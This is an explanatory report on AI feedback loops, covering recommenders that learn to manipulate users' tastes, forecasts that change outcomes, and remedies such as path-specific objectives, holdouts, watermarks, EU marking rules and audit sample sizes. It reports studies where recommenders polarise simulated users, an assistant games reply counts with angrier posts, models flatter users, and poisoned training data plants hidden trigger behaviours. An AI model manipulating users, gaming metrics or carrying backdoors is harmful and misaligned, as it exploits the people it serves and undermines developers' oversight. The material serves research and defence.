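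Swapping didn't noticeably reduce the drift in the news recommender. Krueger and colleagues believe this is because the copies start with the same users but diverge, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in another. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, add that each learner eventually returns to a copy it has already changed, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. When they repeated the experiment, swapping slowed learning at first, which also slowed the drift. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, which led to more drift.

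A real site can't copy its audience, so it would have to rotate recommenders between separate groups of users. This creates a further problem because the method assumes that those groups don't influence one another.

### Recommenders trained for long-term engagement

Reinforcement learning for long-term engagement reveals the incentive more directly than population-based training, which reveals it as a side effect, because it credits each recommendation for later clicks as well as its own. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study the case where a recommender trained this way manipulates people's opinions to increase their later engagement.

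Under one definition, user tampering is learnable if changing the user would increase the system's expected reward, which roughly corresponds to the system having an incentive to do it. The system exploits tampering if the same training, in an imagined world where recommendations don't affect later preferences, would produce a system that ever makes a different recommendation. The definition is clear, but a company can apply it only in a simulation, because it can't switch off the effect of its recommendations on real users.

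In their simulation, a recommender shows each user 30 political articles, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own side. Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones. Showing 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks. If showing six right-wing articles first raised the user's click rate on left-wing ones to 70 per cent, those six and the 24 left-wing articles that followed would get 0.6 + 16.8 = 17.4 clicks.

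A Q-learning recommender learned to polarise simulated users. It first identified which side a user was on. It then showed left-wing and right-wing users mostly articles from the opposing side, and spent the second half of the sequence on articles they now agreed with even more strongly. It did not do this with centrists, because the simulation gave it no way to polarise them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple policy that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the source that had done best. It earned similar rewards, which they take as evidence that a recommender can do well without tampering. This comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because the simple policy also polarised users without being trained to. About a third of its random articles came from the opposing side, and these caused the polarisation.

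Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed the polarising effect, based on research in which exposure to opposing views sometimes increased polarisation. The YouTube-like experiments with real people found that slanted recommendations had little effect on policy opinions, so a real recommender might have much less to gain. Kasirzadeh and Evans also chose a form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best strategy in a small problem. Commercial systems use neural networks on far larger problems and might never find the best strategy.

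Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared training for immediate and for long-term engagement. Their simulated users gradually adopt tastes that the content they expect to see will satisfy. Users with certain tastes also choose more predictably, so a recommender gets more engagement by moving people towards those tastes. The table shows how much users valued what they chose, judged by three sets of tastes:

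| Recommender | Users' current tastes | Their original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement did best on the measure a company would normally see. But judged by the users' original tastes, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. Training for immediate engagement moved users in the same direction, but less far.

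The penalised recommender's training rewarded all three columns equally, so its higher scores in the last two are unsurprising. The loss of engagement is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call it slight, but it is about 30 per cent, which a company that sells advertising would probably not accept voluntarily.

They also tested whether a company could estimate these shifts before launching a recommender. They trained a model on simulated users' past choices and used it to predict how tastes would change. The model overestimated the unpenalised long-term recommender's total across the three columns, predicting 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33, but it still ranked that recommender below the penalised one. The method requires a good account of how people choose between items. The researchers also set up the simulation so that a recommender would gain from manipulation, and they point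 out that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders cause such shifts in practice.

### Language models that read their own results

A language model can go through a similar process without retraining if it sees how people responded to its earlier outputs. Suppose an assistant runs a shop's social media account and is instructed to get more replies. Each morning it checks how many replies its previous posts received. Angry posts attract more replies, so it imitates them, and the next day the most successful posts it has to imitate are even angrier. Both the number of replies and the harm to the shop's reputation increase.

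This is an in-context feedback loop because the effect occurs through the text that the model reads while working. The record of replies has the selective effect that population-based training had in the earlier experiments. Testing the model on single questions would miss the problem, since it develops over many posts. A developer could run the assistant in a simulation for several weeks, once with the reply counts and once without them, and measure both the tone of the posts and the number of replies.

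User feedback can have bad effects without giving a system an incentive to change later data. The reward used to train OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update included users' ratings. Flattery can earn a good rating immediately, so the reward could encourage flattery even if it had no effect on what users did next. To show that the model gained by changing its future data, OpenAI would have to find that flattery made people easier to please in later conversations and that training rewarded this effect.

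The experiments on recommenders used much simpler systems than current language models. These experiments are a reason to run such tests on language models, but they don't show how often those models would fail.

### Rewarding only the present step

Training a system only on its immediate results is meant to remove the reward for changing later data, but it doesn't guarantee that the system won't learn to do so. Simple learners trained this way passed Krueger and colleagues' tests, while systems trained with the outer loop or Q-learning could still fail, even when set to ignore future reward.

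A company can also create an outer loop without writing any code for it. Suppose engineers train each new recommender only on the current click, but every quarter they keep whichever version had the highest engagement. A version that has made its users more predictable has an advantage in that comparison. An evaluator therefore needs to know how the company chooses between models as well as how it trains them.

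Ignoring the future also has a drawback, because some long-term effects are good. A recommender trained on immediate clicks isn't rewarded for introducing someone to a subject that they come to enjoy. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest, but don't test, combining several models. The one that represents the user's engagement would account only for immediate effects, while others would plan ahead for different interests, such as those of the people who make the content.

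### Leaving out a causal path

Farquhar and colleagues propose a way for a system to plan ahead without gaining from certain kinds of change. They draw a diagram of the causes and effects that link its decisions to the reward. If a chain of arrows runs from a decision through people's preferences to the reward, the system has an incentive to control those preferences. A path-specific objective removes that chain from the calculation used in training.

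The method is meant for what they call delicate parts of the world, such as political beliefs, where it is hard to say what the right outcome would be and easy to do harm on purpose. Let a be an action that the system might take, ā a default action, and Z(ā) the state that the delicate part would have been in after the default. Training then maximises

U(a, Z(ā)),

the reward from taking action a if the delicate part had developed as it would have after ā.

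Suppose a reader clicks on 40 per cent of sports articles and 30 per cent of political ones, but a week of political articles would raise the political rate to 60 per cent. Ordinary long-term training credits political articles with the 60 per cent, while a path-specific objective credits them with the original 30 per cent, so a system trained with that objective recommends sport.

A system trained with a path-specific objective can still respond to changes that have already happened. In the researchers' toy example, a robot can take a long path to an ice cream for a reward of 1, or a short path for a reward of 10. Someone is standing on the short path, and the robot would have to push them into a river to use it. Ordinary training teaches the robot to push the person. With a path-specific objective, the robot takes the long path, but if it accidentally knocks the person into the river, it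 uses the short one.

Farquhar and colleagues tried three versions of this method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. One estimated readers' preferences by simulating a random recommender, another by assuming a simple rule for how tastes develop, and the third by keeping the original preferences. All three reduced the drift in readers' interests by a similar amount with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time.

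Z(ā) is difficult to estimate outside a simulation. Farquhar and colleagues explain that no experiment can identify these effects over more than one step without further assumptions, because nobody can observe the same user both with and without the recommendations. Using old preferences avoids the need for this estimate but can make the service worse. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who independently becomes interested in politics but keeps getting few political articles because the system relies on an outdated model of the user's tastes.

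### Scoring forecasts that change the outcome

Another possible remedy for systems that publish forecasts is to change how they are scored. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting the probabilities it believes. This works only if the forecast can't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

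Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast, so if the newspaper publishes a probability of p, the actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent all come true. The table shows what each would earn under the quadratic rule, a standard proper scoring rule based on squared error, along with a forecast that a run is certain:

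| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

A forecast that a run is certain earns the highest score, although it is slightly wrong and makes a run very likely. As with the coin, the forecast that influences the outcome most scores best. An accurate forecast for a safe bank earns the same score as an accurate forecast for a failing one.

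Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one where only the true belief earns the top score, has this problem in some situations. It can occur even when the forecast's influence is weak and only one forecast would come true. For the quadratic rule with two outcomes, they also derive a limit on the error:

|p − f(p)| ≤ L|p − ½|,

where p is the best-scoring forecast and L is the most that the actual probability can change for each unit of change in the forecast. In the coin example, L was 0.25 and the best-scoring forecast was 90 per cent, which gives a limit of 0.25 × 40 = 10 percentage points. That is exactly how far off the forecast was.

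With two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as the developer likes. But the penalty for the same mistake must then vary enormously between probabilities, so an AI trained with such a rule might forecast well near 67 per cent and badly near 50. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, though Oesterheld and colleagues note that it covers only particular forms of influence. They prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a level that depends on the strength of the influence. In their simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen influence, the average error was equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another.

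They suggest changing the training procedure instead. If training treats the latest outcomes as fixed while it adjusts the forecast, the forecaster gains nothing by influencing those outcomes. Repeated retraining works this way. In the bank example, a forecast that starts below 60 per cent ends at 10 per cent, and one that starts above 60 per cent ends at 90 per cent. Training no longer rewards the forecaster for causing a run, but the first forecast can still determine whether the bank is likely to fail.

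### Influence that remains without an incentive

The main objection to all of these remedies, as the bank example illustrates, is that removing an incentive doesn't remove the influence. Farquhar and colleagues found the same in the news simulation, where even a random recommender caused some drift because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more drift because they showed the same topics more often. A system could therefore pass every test of its incentives and still change people substantially.

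Farquhar and colleagues reply that removing the incentive is enough if the delicate part of the world is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut when handled at random. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already encounter many different influences and can think critically about them.

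This is a reasonable reply when harm requires a precise strategy, such as showing people opposing articles first and agreeable ones later. It doesn't help when ordinary use causes the harm, as in the policing model. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that one example can show that something is unstable, but that stability is hard to prove and depends on the circumstances.

Krueger and colleagues add that preventing all influence would be the wrong aim, since good arguments and evidence also change people's minds. A system with an incentive to keep preferences fixed might suppress those changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which students may not graduate so that schools can help them. A model scored on accuracy loses points whenever that help succeeds. If its training took account of later outcomes, it could score higher by flagging students the school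 probably could not help. Hiding that incentive would be worthwhile even though the district wants the predictions to change what happens.

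## Limiting indirect influence

Removing an incentive leaves the influence in place, so a company may also want to limit how much its system's outputs change later decisions. It could limit the volume of outputs that reach the training data, their content, the change in the model at each retraining, or the total change since launch. All four limits are easy to write into a policy, but a system can stay within any of the first three limits and still have a large effect, and nobody can reliably calculate the total change since launch.

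### Why simple caps fail

If a developer limits text from its own models to a fixed share of the next model's training data, a larger dataset can include more of that text, which may be enough to change the model's behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many documents it took to teach a model one unwanted behaviour. About 250 were enough for models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its data. A cap of 0.001 per cent would have allowed about 70 such documents for the smallest model and about 1,500 for the largest.

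The behaviour was narrow, since the models wrote gibberish after a particular phrase and otherwise worked normally. The researchers say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. It may also take much more ordinary AI-written text to affect a model, because nobody wrote that text to teach a model a specific response.

Later experiments suggest that the small fixed number doesn't apply to every behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a more complex behaviour in a model with 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents in the training data, the finished model showed the behaviour at least once in 32 attempts on at most 1.4 per cent of prompts. With ten times the larger dose, which made up 0.1 per cent of the training data, the figure was 20 per cent. Each result comes from a single training run.

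Even where a text's share of the training data matters, a stricter cap on that share may achieve less than expected. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how far planted text shifted a model's preference between two options. In a model with 65 million parameters, the shift was 18.6 percentage points when planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the data and 3 points when it made up 0.001 per cent. About a sixth of the effect therefore remained after a hundredfold cut in the share. Later training to follow instructions also reduced the shift, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 per cent.

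The share also matters for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a known share s of the training text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The increase was roughly Csᵃ, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Halving the share halves the increase if a is 1 and cuts it by three-quarters if a is 2. A developer who tests a small model to choose a cap on the share may therefore choose the wrong cap for a large one.

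Adding clean data can strengthen a model's indirect influence. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained only on those lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written, without the instruction, for other users. A student trained on the combined data answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, although the original lists made up less than 5 per cent of that data.

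They suggest that the clean lists provided a contrast. If every list is for Michael, training can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the task, but lists for other users make the name stand out. The effect required a minimum number of the original lists, and the experiment used small models. Still, the result shows that a developer could test a dataset by itself, find nothing wrong, and then create the problem by mixing it with clean data.

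A cap on content fails when the trait doesn't appear in the content, as in subliminal learning. Capping the change at each retraining can also fail, because small changes can add up. In the policing model with crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, where the force retrains only on the latest records, District B's share of patrols rises from 50 to 90 per cent in 23 rounds. A cap of 3 percentage points per round would not prevent this, because the share never rises by more than 2.4 points in one round.

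### Why the total resists a numerical bound

A cap on total change would catch this, but the company would have to predict the total. Suppose the first retraining on a system's outputs shifts the model by one unit, and each later retraining passes on a fraction r of the previous shift. The total T is then

T = 1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r).

Multiplying the series by r removes its first term, so rT = T − 1, which gives the result. It holds only if r is below 1. In the coin example, r was 0.25, so a first shift of 5 percentage points led to a total of 6.7. Larger values of r make the total much harder to predict:

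| r | Total after 5 retrainings | Long-run total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | No limit |

A company that estimates r at 0.8, give or take 0.1, has to allow for any total from 3.3 to 10. With a margin of 0.2, it can't rule out a shift that grows without limit. If r is near 0.9, the company needs to know it to within about 0.01 to predict the total to within 10 per cent, and few real experiments are that precise. Over the next five retrainings, shown in the middle column, an estimate of 0.8 with a margin of 0.1 gives a range of only 2.8 to 4.1. A company can therefore make a credible promise about the next few retrainings more easily than about the long run.

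Sometimes r can be calculated by counting examples. Taori and Hashimoto's limit on bias, (m + k)/m, equals 1/(1 − r) when r is k/(m + k), the share of new examples that the model labelled. But their proof assumes that only the labels change. In most loops, the company has to estimate r from how people respond, and it may see only some of the routes that pass a shift on. If its own log passes on 0.5 of a shift and another company's data pass on 0.4, r is 0.9 and the true total is 10, but the company would estimate a total of 2 from testing only its own log.

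The formula is still useful for comparing safeguards. Halving the first shift halves the total, and so does reducing r from 0.9 to 0.8. Reducing r from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the total by four-fifths.

### Freezing or slowing retraining

If a company stops retraining a model, the model can't learn from its own outputs. Retraining less often only delays the effect. If each retraining adds 80 per cent as much to the effect as the one before (r = 0.8), a loop reaches 93 per cent of its long-run total after a year of monthly retraining, and 59 per cent after a year of quarterly retraining. The delay gives the company longer to notice a problem.

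A frozen model gradually goes out of date. Taori and Hashimoto found that retraining image classifiers on newer data made them more accurate but also more biased, so a company that freezes such a model avoids the extra bias but misses the gain in accuracy.

A freeze commonly fails because other parts of the system keep learning. At Pinterest, the component that stored successful results could have kept changing the list even if the ranking model had stayed the same. The advertising program in the news example would also keep reading new popularity scores. A frozen ranker still affects which clicks the site records, so if the site retrains after two years, the new model learns from two years of clicks that the old one influenced.

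### Keeping a holdout

A holdout is a group of users or a body of data that a company keeps away from a system's outputs. For example, a news site could show articles in order of publication to 5 per cent of its readers. Their clicks would show what people choose without the site's ranker, and the site could also use those clicks for training. The holdout can show when the ranker's influence on everyone else has become large enough to need a limit, but it doesn't reduce that influence.

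The holdout must have separate training data as well as separate users. If a model trained on everyone's clicks chooses the holdout's articles, the main ranker still affects what the holdout sees. Brennan and colleagues found signs of this kind of influence between countries that shared training data.

Separating the data causes an error if the groups differ in size, because a model trained on 950,000 readers may beat one trained on a holdout of 50,000 simply by having more data. Brennan and colleagues describe a remedy that uses three groups. In this example, the site would compare the holdout with another 50,000 readers, who would get the usual ranking from a separate model trained on their own clicks. The remaining 900,000 readers would get the usual service and stay out of the comparison. If each reader visits once and about 10 per cent click, groups of 50,000 can reliably show a difference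 of about half a percentage point. Detecting smaller effects would require larger groups, so more people would get the worse service.

A holdout can't reveal an effect that reaches everyone. If publishers write more celebrity news because the ranker promotes it, readers in the holdout will see more celebrity news too. Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because their text enters a web that everyone shares. A holdout also has to last longer than the loop takes to develop, so a three-month holdout won't show the effect of loans that fail after a year.

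### Making some choices at random

Random recommendations, known as exploration, produce data that don't depend on the ranker's earlier choices. Suppose a site makes a million recommendations a day, and readers click on 10 per cent of the ranked ones but only 2 per cent of random ones. The immediate cost is then:

| Random share | Clicks on ranked items | Clicks on random items | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
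| 0% | 100,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 99,000 | 200 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 95,000 | 1,000 | 4% |

The loss can't exceed the random share, even if nobody clicks on a random item, unless poor recommendations put people off the rest of the site, which can happen. An experiment on Bing, for example, ended after a week because users reacted to the poorer results.

The number of items largely determines whether random exploration is worthwhile. With 1 per cent exploration and 100 articles, each article gets 3,000 random displays a month and about 60 clicks, enough for a rough estimate of its appeal. With 10,000 articles, each gets 30 displays and, on average, less than one click. The site could limit random displays to the 100 most promising articles, but it would then collect no data on the rest.

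Pinterest's experience suggests that random data can improve a ranker, but mixing them with the ordinary log can easily remove the benefit. At 1 per cent exploration, only 0.2 per cent of clicks come from random recommendations, so they would have little effect on a model trained on all clicks equally. The site has to train on the random data separately, give them extra weight, or use them to estimate the chance that readers see each position and weight the whole log accordingly. If the random data carried half the total weight in training, r might fall from 0.8 to about 0.4, which would reduce the long-run total from 5 to 1.7.

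Random choices cost much more in lending. A lender that rejects 10,000 people could approve 1 per cent of them at random to find out whether they repay. If each loan is €5,000 and 30 of the 100 borrowers repay nothing, the lender loses €150,000 before counting interest from the others. Getting a loan they couldn't repay may also leave some of the 30 worse off.

### Keeping data from before deployment

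An archive of data from before a system's launch gives later models a source that the system didn't affect. Keeping such data in the training set as new data are added, instead of replacing them, prevented the steady decline seen in some experiments on model collapse. Auditors can also use the archive to compare the model with how people wrote or behaved earlier. The archive costs little beyond storage if the company creates it before launch, but the company can't go back and collect the data later.

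The protection an archive provides weakens as other data accumulate. An archive that makes up a fifth of a training set makes up a tenth once the set has doubled in size. A developer can repeat the old material to give it more weight, but its outdated facts and prejudices then gain weight too. The developer therefore also needs new human data, which are harder to verify.

An early date doesn't guarantee that data are free of AI influence. A web page's owner may have rewritten it after the date it carries. Earlier systems also influenced older data. Taori and Hashimoto note that model-written training data had already caused problems in machine translation by 2011. A recommender's archive from before its latest ranker still contains clicks that the previous ranker influenced, so the archive should record which systems were running when the company collected each part of it.

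### Removing or labelling a system's own outputs

A developer can store a copy or fingerprint of everything its model writes and remove matches from later training data. Exact matching takes little compute, but it misses text that people have edited and text written by other companies' models. A stricter filter will also remove useful text.

Developers also often act too late. OpenAI found the source of its models' habit of mentioning goblins only after GPT-5.5 had started training, so it was too late to filter creature words out of that model's training data. A developer that records the source of each example from the start can remove a bad batch before the next training run, without having to guess which examples belong to it from the words they contain.

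Labelling keeps the data but records which system produced or selected them. It is the easiest measure to apply to a company's own logs, since it may need only one extra field for the model version. It also lets someone remove the data later if a problem appears.

Putting the label in the text that a model trains on is riskier, as Clarke and colleagues found in a related experiment. They trained a model on examples of cheating on a task's scoring, each with an instruction to cheat, so that the model wouldn't misbehave without that instruction. When they added good examples with an ordinary instruction, the rate of harmful answers stayed about the same under the ordinary instruction but rose from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent under the instruction to cheat. Because the label confined the behaviour without removing it, a developer who labels training text in this way should test the finished model both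 with and without the label.

### Using different base models for teacher and student

Using a teacher whose base model differs from the student's prevents the kind of transfer that subliminal learning depends on. The developer has to pay for a second model or use another company's, which may be a worse teacher or have terms that forbid this use. The developer also needs enough information about both models to be sure that they don't share a base.

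Visible habits would still spread, and changing the teacher would not prevent the broad habits that training can create without one. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on old bird names taken directly from an 1838 book, again with the name Michael in each prompt. With 600 of these examples, the model sounded like someone from the 19th century in 8.1 per cent of its answers to prompts with that name. After they added 20,000 examples with modern bird names and other users' names, the figure rose to 71.9 per cent.

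### Watermarks and detection

A developer who wants to keep AI text out of training data also has to deal with text from other companies' models. Detectors such as the one in Pew Research Center's study estimate from the writing whether a model produced it. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's output. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) explains that text watermarking uses a secret key to make some words slightly more likely than others that would fit equally well. Someone with the key can then check whether those words are unusually common.

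Suppose half the words in ordinary writing count as favoured, and the watermark raises that share to 60 per cent. A text of 1,000 words would contain about 600 favoured words instead of 500. Chance normally moves the count by only about 16, so the watermark is easy to detect. A 20-word reply would contain about 12 instead of 10, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Rewriting weakens the pattern. If someone replaces half the words in the longer text, the expected count drops to 550. About one human text in 1,000 would reach that count by chance, so a developer who used 550 as the threshold when filtering a billion human pages would discard about a million of them. A higher threshold would discard fewer human pages but let more rewritten AI text through. According to Infostart, reworking a text can practically erase the pattern, while the hidden marks in images can survive cropping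 and compression.

Detecting AI output from different companies was still difficult in 2026. EU law requires marking techniques to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (one company's tools can read another's marks). IPTC, a standards body for the news media, says that no existing technique meets all four requirements. Someone checking a text for watermarks has to test for each company's system in turn.

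A filter can also miss a lot of text while appearing accurate. Suppose 100,000 of a million pages are AI-written, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the human pages. The filter removes 90,000 AI pages and 9,000 human ones, leaving 10,000 AI pages, or about 1.1 per cent of the remaining text. If the pages the detector misses come mostly from one model, the next model may still pick up that model's habits.

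### The marking duty in EU law

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms that this date has passed, so the duty now covers both groups. Infostart reports that breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

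Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) says that the European Commission and the EU's AI Board have recognised the code as adequate for this purpose. However, such codes don't create a presumption of conformity under the amending regulation, so signing the code doesn't automatically prove that a company meets the law.

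The code also allows imperfect marks. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories promise to make marks impossible to remove "to the best of their abilities". The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the code requires effective and reliable techniques only as far as technically feasible, and that most of its interoperability requirements don't exist yet. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic had nonetheless explained how it would mark Claude's text, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

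For indirect influence, the exclusions from the duty to mark AI-generated content matter as much as the duty itself. Geekweek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów* reports that, according to the Commission, the duty doesn't cover source code, communication solely between IT systems, or some industrial uses. Companies also don't have to mark material they generated before 2 August 2026. A data filter written by Claude and messages between two programs could therefore remain unmarked. The duty also doesn't apply to a ranker's order or a lender's rejection, because neither is synthetic content.

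Article 50 also doesn't require anyone to check for the marks when collecting training data. The marks give developers a better chance of recognising AI text, but developers still have to decide whether to remove it.

### Reasons to leave a loop in place

Systems also improve by learning from their own use. When people correct a speech recogniser's mistakes, the next version may understand them better. Pinterest's TransAct ranker seems to have improved by learning from users' responses to its better suggestions. Limits can block these gains along with the harm. If r is 0.8 and an update improves the results by 1 point, the loop could eventually raise the gain to 5 points. Cutting r to 0.5 would reduce that gain to 2 points.

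The argument for leaving a loop alone is strongest when correct answers enter the training data whatever the system predicts. Weather stations record whether it rained even when the forecast was wrong, so retraining can correct the error. But a lender that rejects a good borrower never finds out that the borrower would have repaid. The argument is also stronger when people can easily notice and reverse the effect. Someone can skip a bad film recommendation in seconds, but a person denied a loan may not be able to start a business.

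An improvement in the company's own metric isn't enough reason to leave a feedback loop in place, because the loop may have changed what the metric measures. For example, a recommender can increase engagement by making users more predictable. Before deciding to keep the loop, the company should check it against something the system doesn't affect, such as a holdout or an independent survey of users.

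### Choosing between the measures

The best measure depends on how the influence reaches the later decision, and each leaves something untreated:

| Route | Measure to try first | What it leaves untreated |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking affects which clicks a site records | Random choices, with a record of positions | Other companies' programs that read the site's scores |
| A decision prevents an outcome, as when a lender rejects someone | A few random approvals | People who no longer apply |
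| Models' text enters the web | Dated archives and verified new human text | AI text that the developer fails to recognise |
| A teacher writes a student's training data | A different base model | Visible habits |
| An assistant reads saved notes | Source labels and expiry dates | Decisions already based on a note |

If training rewards a system for changing people, the developer may also need context swapping or a path-specific objective, because none of the measures in the table removes that reward.

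A company has to save its archive and start recording the source of its data before launch. That is also the best time to choose a holdout group, because the group is most useful if its members have never used the system. These steps are worth taking even when nobody yet suspects a harmful loop. Exploration can wait until the company has some idea of the drawbacks and of how much it would learn. For a site with 100 articles, 1 per cent exploration may be worthwhile, but a hospital shouldn't withhold treatment at random just to improve its records.

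Freezing is the best temporary measure when the possible harm is serious and the company can't tell whether r is above or below 1. Before launch, the company should decide what result would trigger a freeze, such as a 5-point gap between the holdout and the comparison group, and who can order it. Otherwise, people whose bonuses depend on engagement may decide whether the gap is large enough to matter. The freeze should also cover the popularity scores and saved notes that other programs read, because those can keep changing after the model has stopped.

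## Auditing indirect influence

An audit of indirect influence has to establish what the later system would have done without the earlier outputs. In the news example, the auditor would need to know whether the advertising program would have kept buying space next to the regional paper if the ranker had never put the paper's stories in fifteenth place. But the site's logs cover only the month when it did.

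The influence of earlier outputs on a later system's action is A₁ − A₀, where A₁ is how often the system takes the action with those outputs in its data, and A₀ is how often it would have done so without them. A longer log makes the estimate of A₁ more precise but doesn't help estimate A₀. In the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, data collected under one model don't generally show how another model would have performed once people were using it.

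The auditor also has to specify what the current ranker is being compared with. Suppose the newspaper's stories got 1,000 clicks under the current ranker, and would have got 4,000 in a list ordered by date and 1,000 under the site's previous ranker. The current ranker reduced the newspaper's clicks by 3,000 compared with the date-ordered list, but made no difference compared with the previous ranker. Both results are correct, so a single figure means little unless the auditor names the alternative.

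### The order of work

The auditor first asks for the list of routes, the logs, the stored versions of the training data, and the dates on which the company collected each version and trained each model. The dates can rule out some routes with little work. An article that a model wrote in June can't have affected the training of a model whose data end in May, though that model might still find the article through a web search. OpenAI needed such dates to explain why GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins after the company had removed the faulty reward. The auditor needs the stored versions because a company that overwrites its training set every month can't rebuild last year's model for comparison.

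The auditor next chooses which later action to test, before looking at any results. It should be something the auditor can count, such as whether the advertising program bought space next to a given source in a given week. An auditor who tests 20 unrelated actions at the usual 5 per cent threshold has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one "effect" when there are none. If the later action belongs to an undeclared consumer, the company's list won't include it, and the auditor has to work from records of who opened the file of scores.

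A holdout can supply A₀ for the comparison if the company set one up early enough and gave it separate training data. If the two groups share training data, symbiosis bias can make them look more alike than they should, or even reverse their order. For a learned model, the auditor can ask the company to retrain it without the suspected outputs. A program with a fixed rule is easier to test because the auditor can rerun it on different inputs. For example, the auditor could give the advertising program a popularity score corrected for position and see whether it still rejected the paper. This replay covers only the last step of the route, so it can't show what readers would have clicked on if the site had shown them a different list.

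### How many cases an audit needs

The last step is to report the uncertainty, which is often large because the effects are small. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a loop has raised a rejection rate from 10.0 to 10.1 per cent. The number of cases needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.100 and 0.101, n is 7.84 × 0.1808 / 0.000001, or roughly 1.4 million cases in each group.

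| Rate rises from 10% to | Cases needed in each group | Extra rejections per billion decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 15,000 | 10 million |
| 10.5% | 58,000 | 5 million |
| 10.1% | 1.4 million | 1 million |
| 10.01% | 141 million | 100,000 |

An effect a tenth as large causes a tenth as many extra rejections, but detecting it takes a sample about a hundred times larger. An effect too small for any ordinary audit to detect may therefore still change a million decisions. A holdout is usually much smaller than the rest of the users, and adding cases to the larger group helps only up to a point. Even with unlimited data on everyone else, detecting the rise to 10.1 per cent would require about 700,000 cases in the holdout.

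The formula treats every case as independent, which is wrong if the same person appears many times. With m decisions per person and a correlation of ρ (rho) between them, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If a recommender makes 50 decisions for each user and ρ is 0.05, the factor is 3.45, and the audit needs about 4.9 million decisions from 98,000 people in each group.

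An auditor with 100,000 independent cases in each group might measure rejection rates of 10.0 and 10.1 per cent and report no significant effect. The 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from −0.16 to +0.36 percentage points. Over a billion decisions, that is between 1.6 million fewer rejections and 3.6 million more. The auditor should report the interval and the smallest effect the audit could have detected.

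### When the comparison changes during the study

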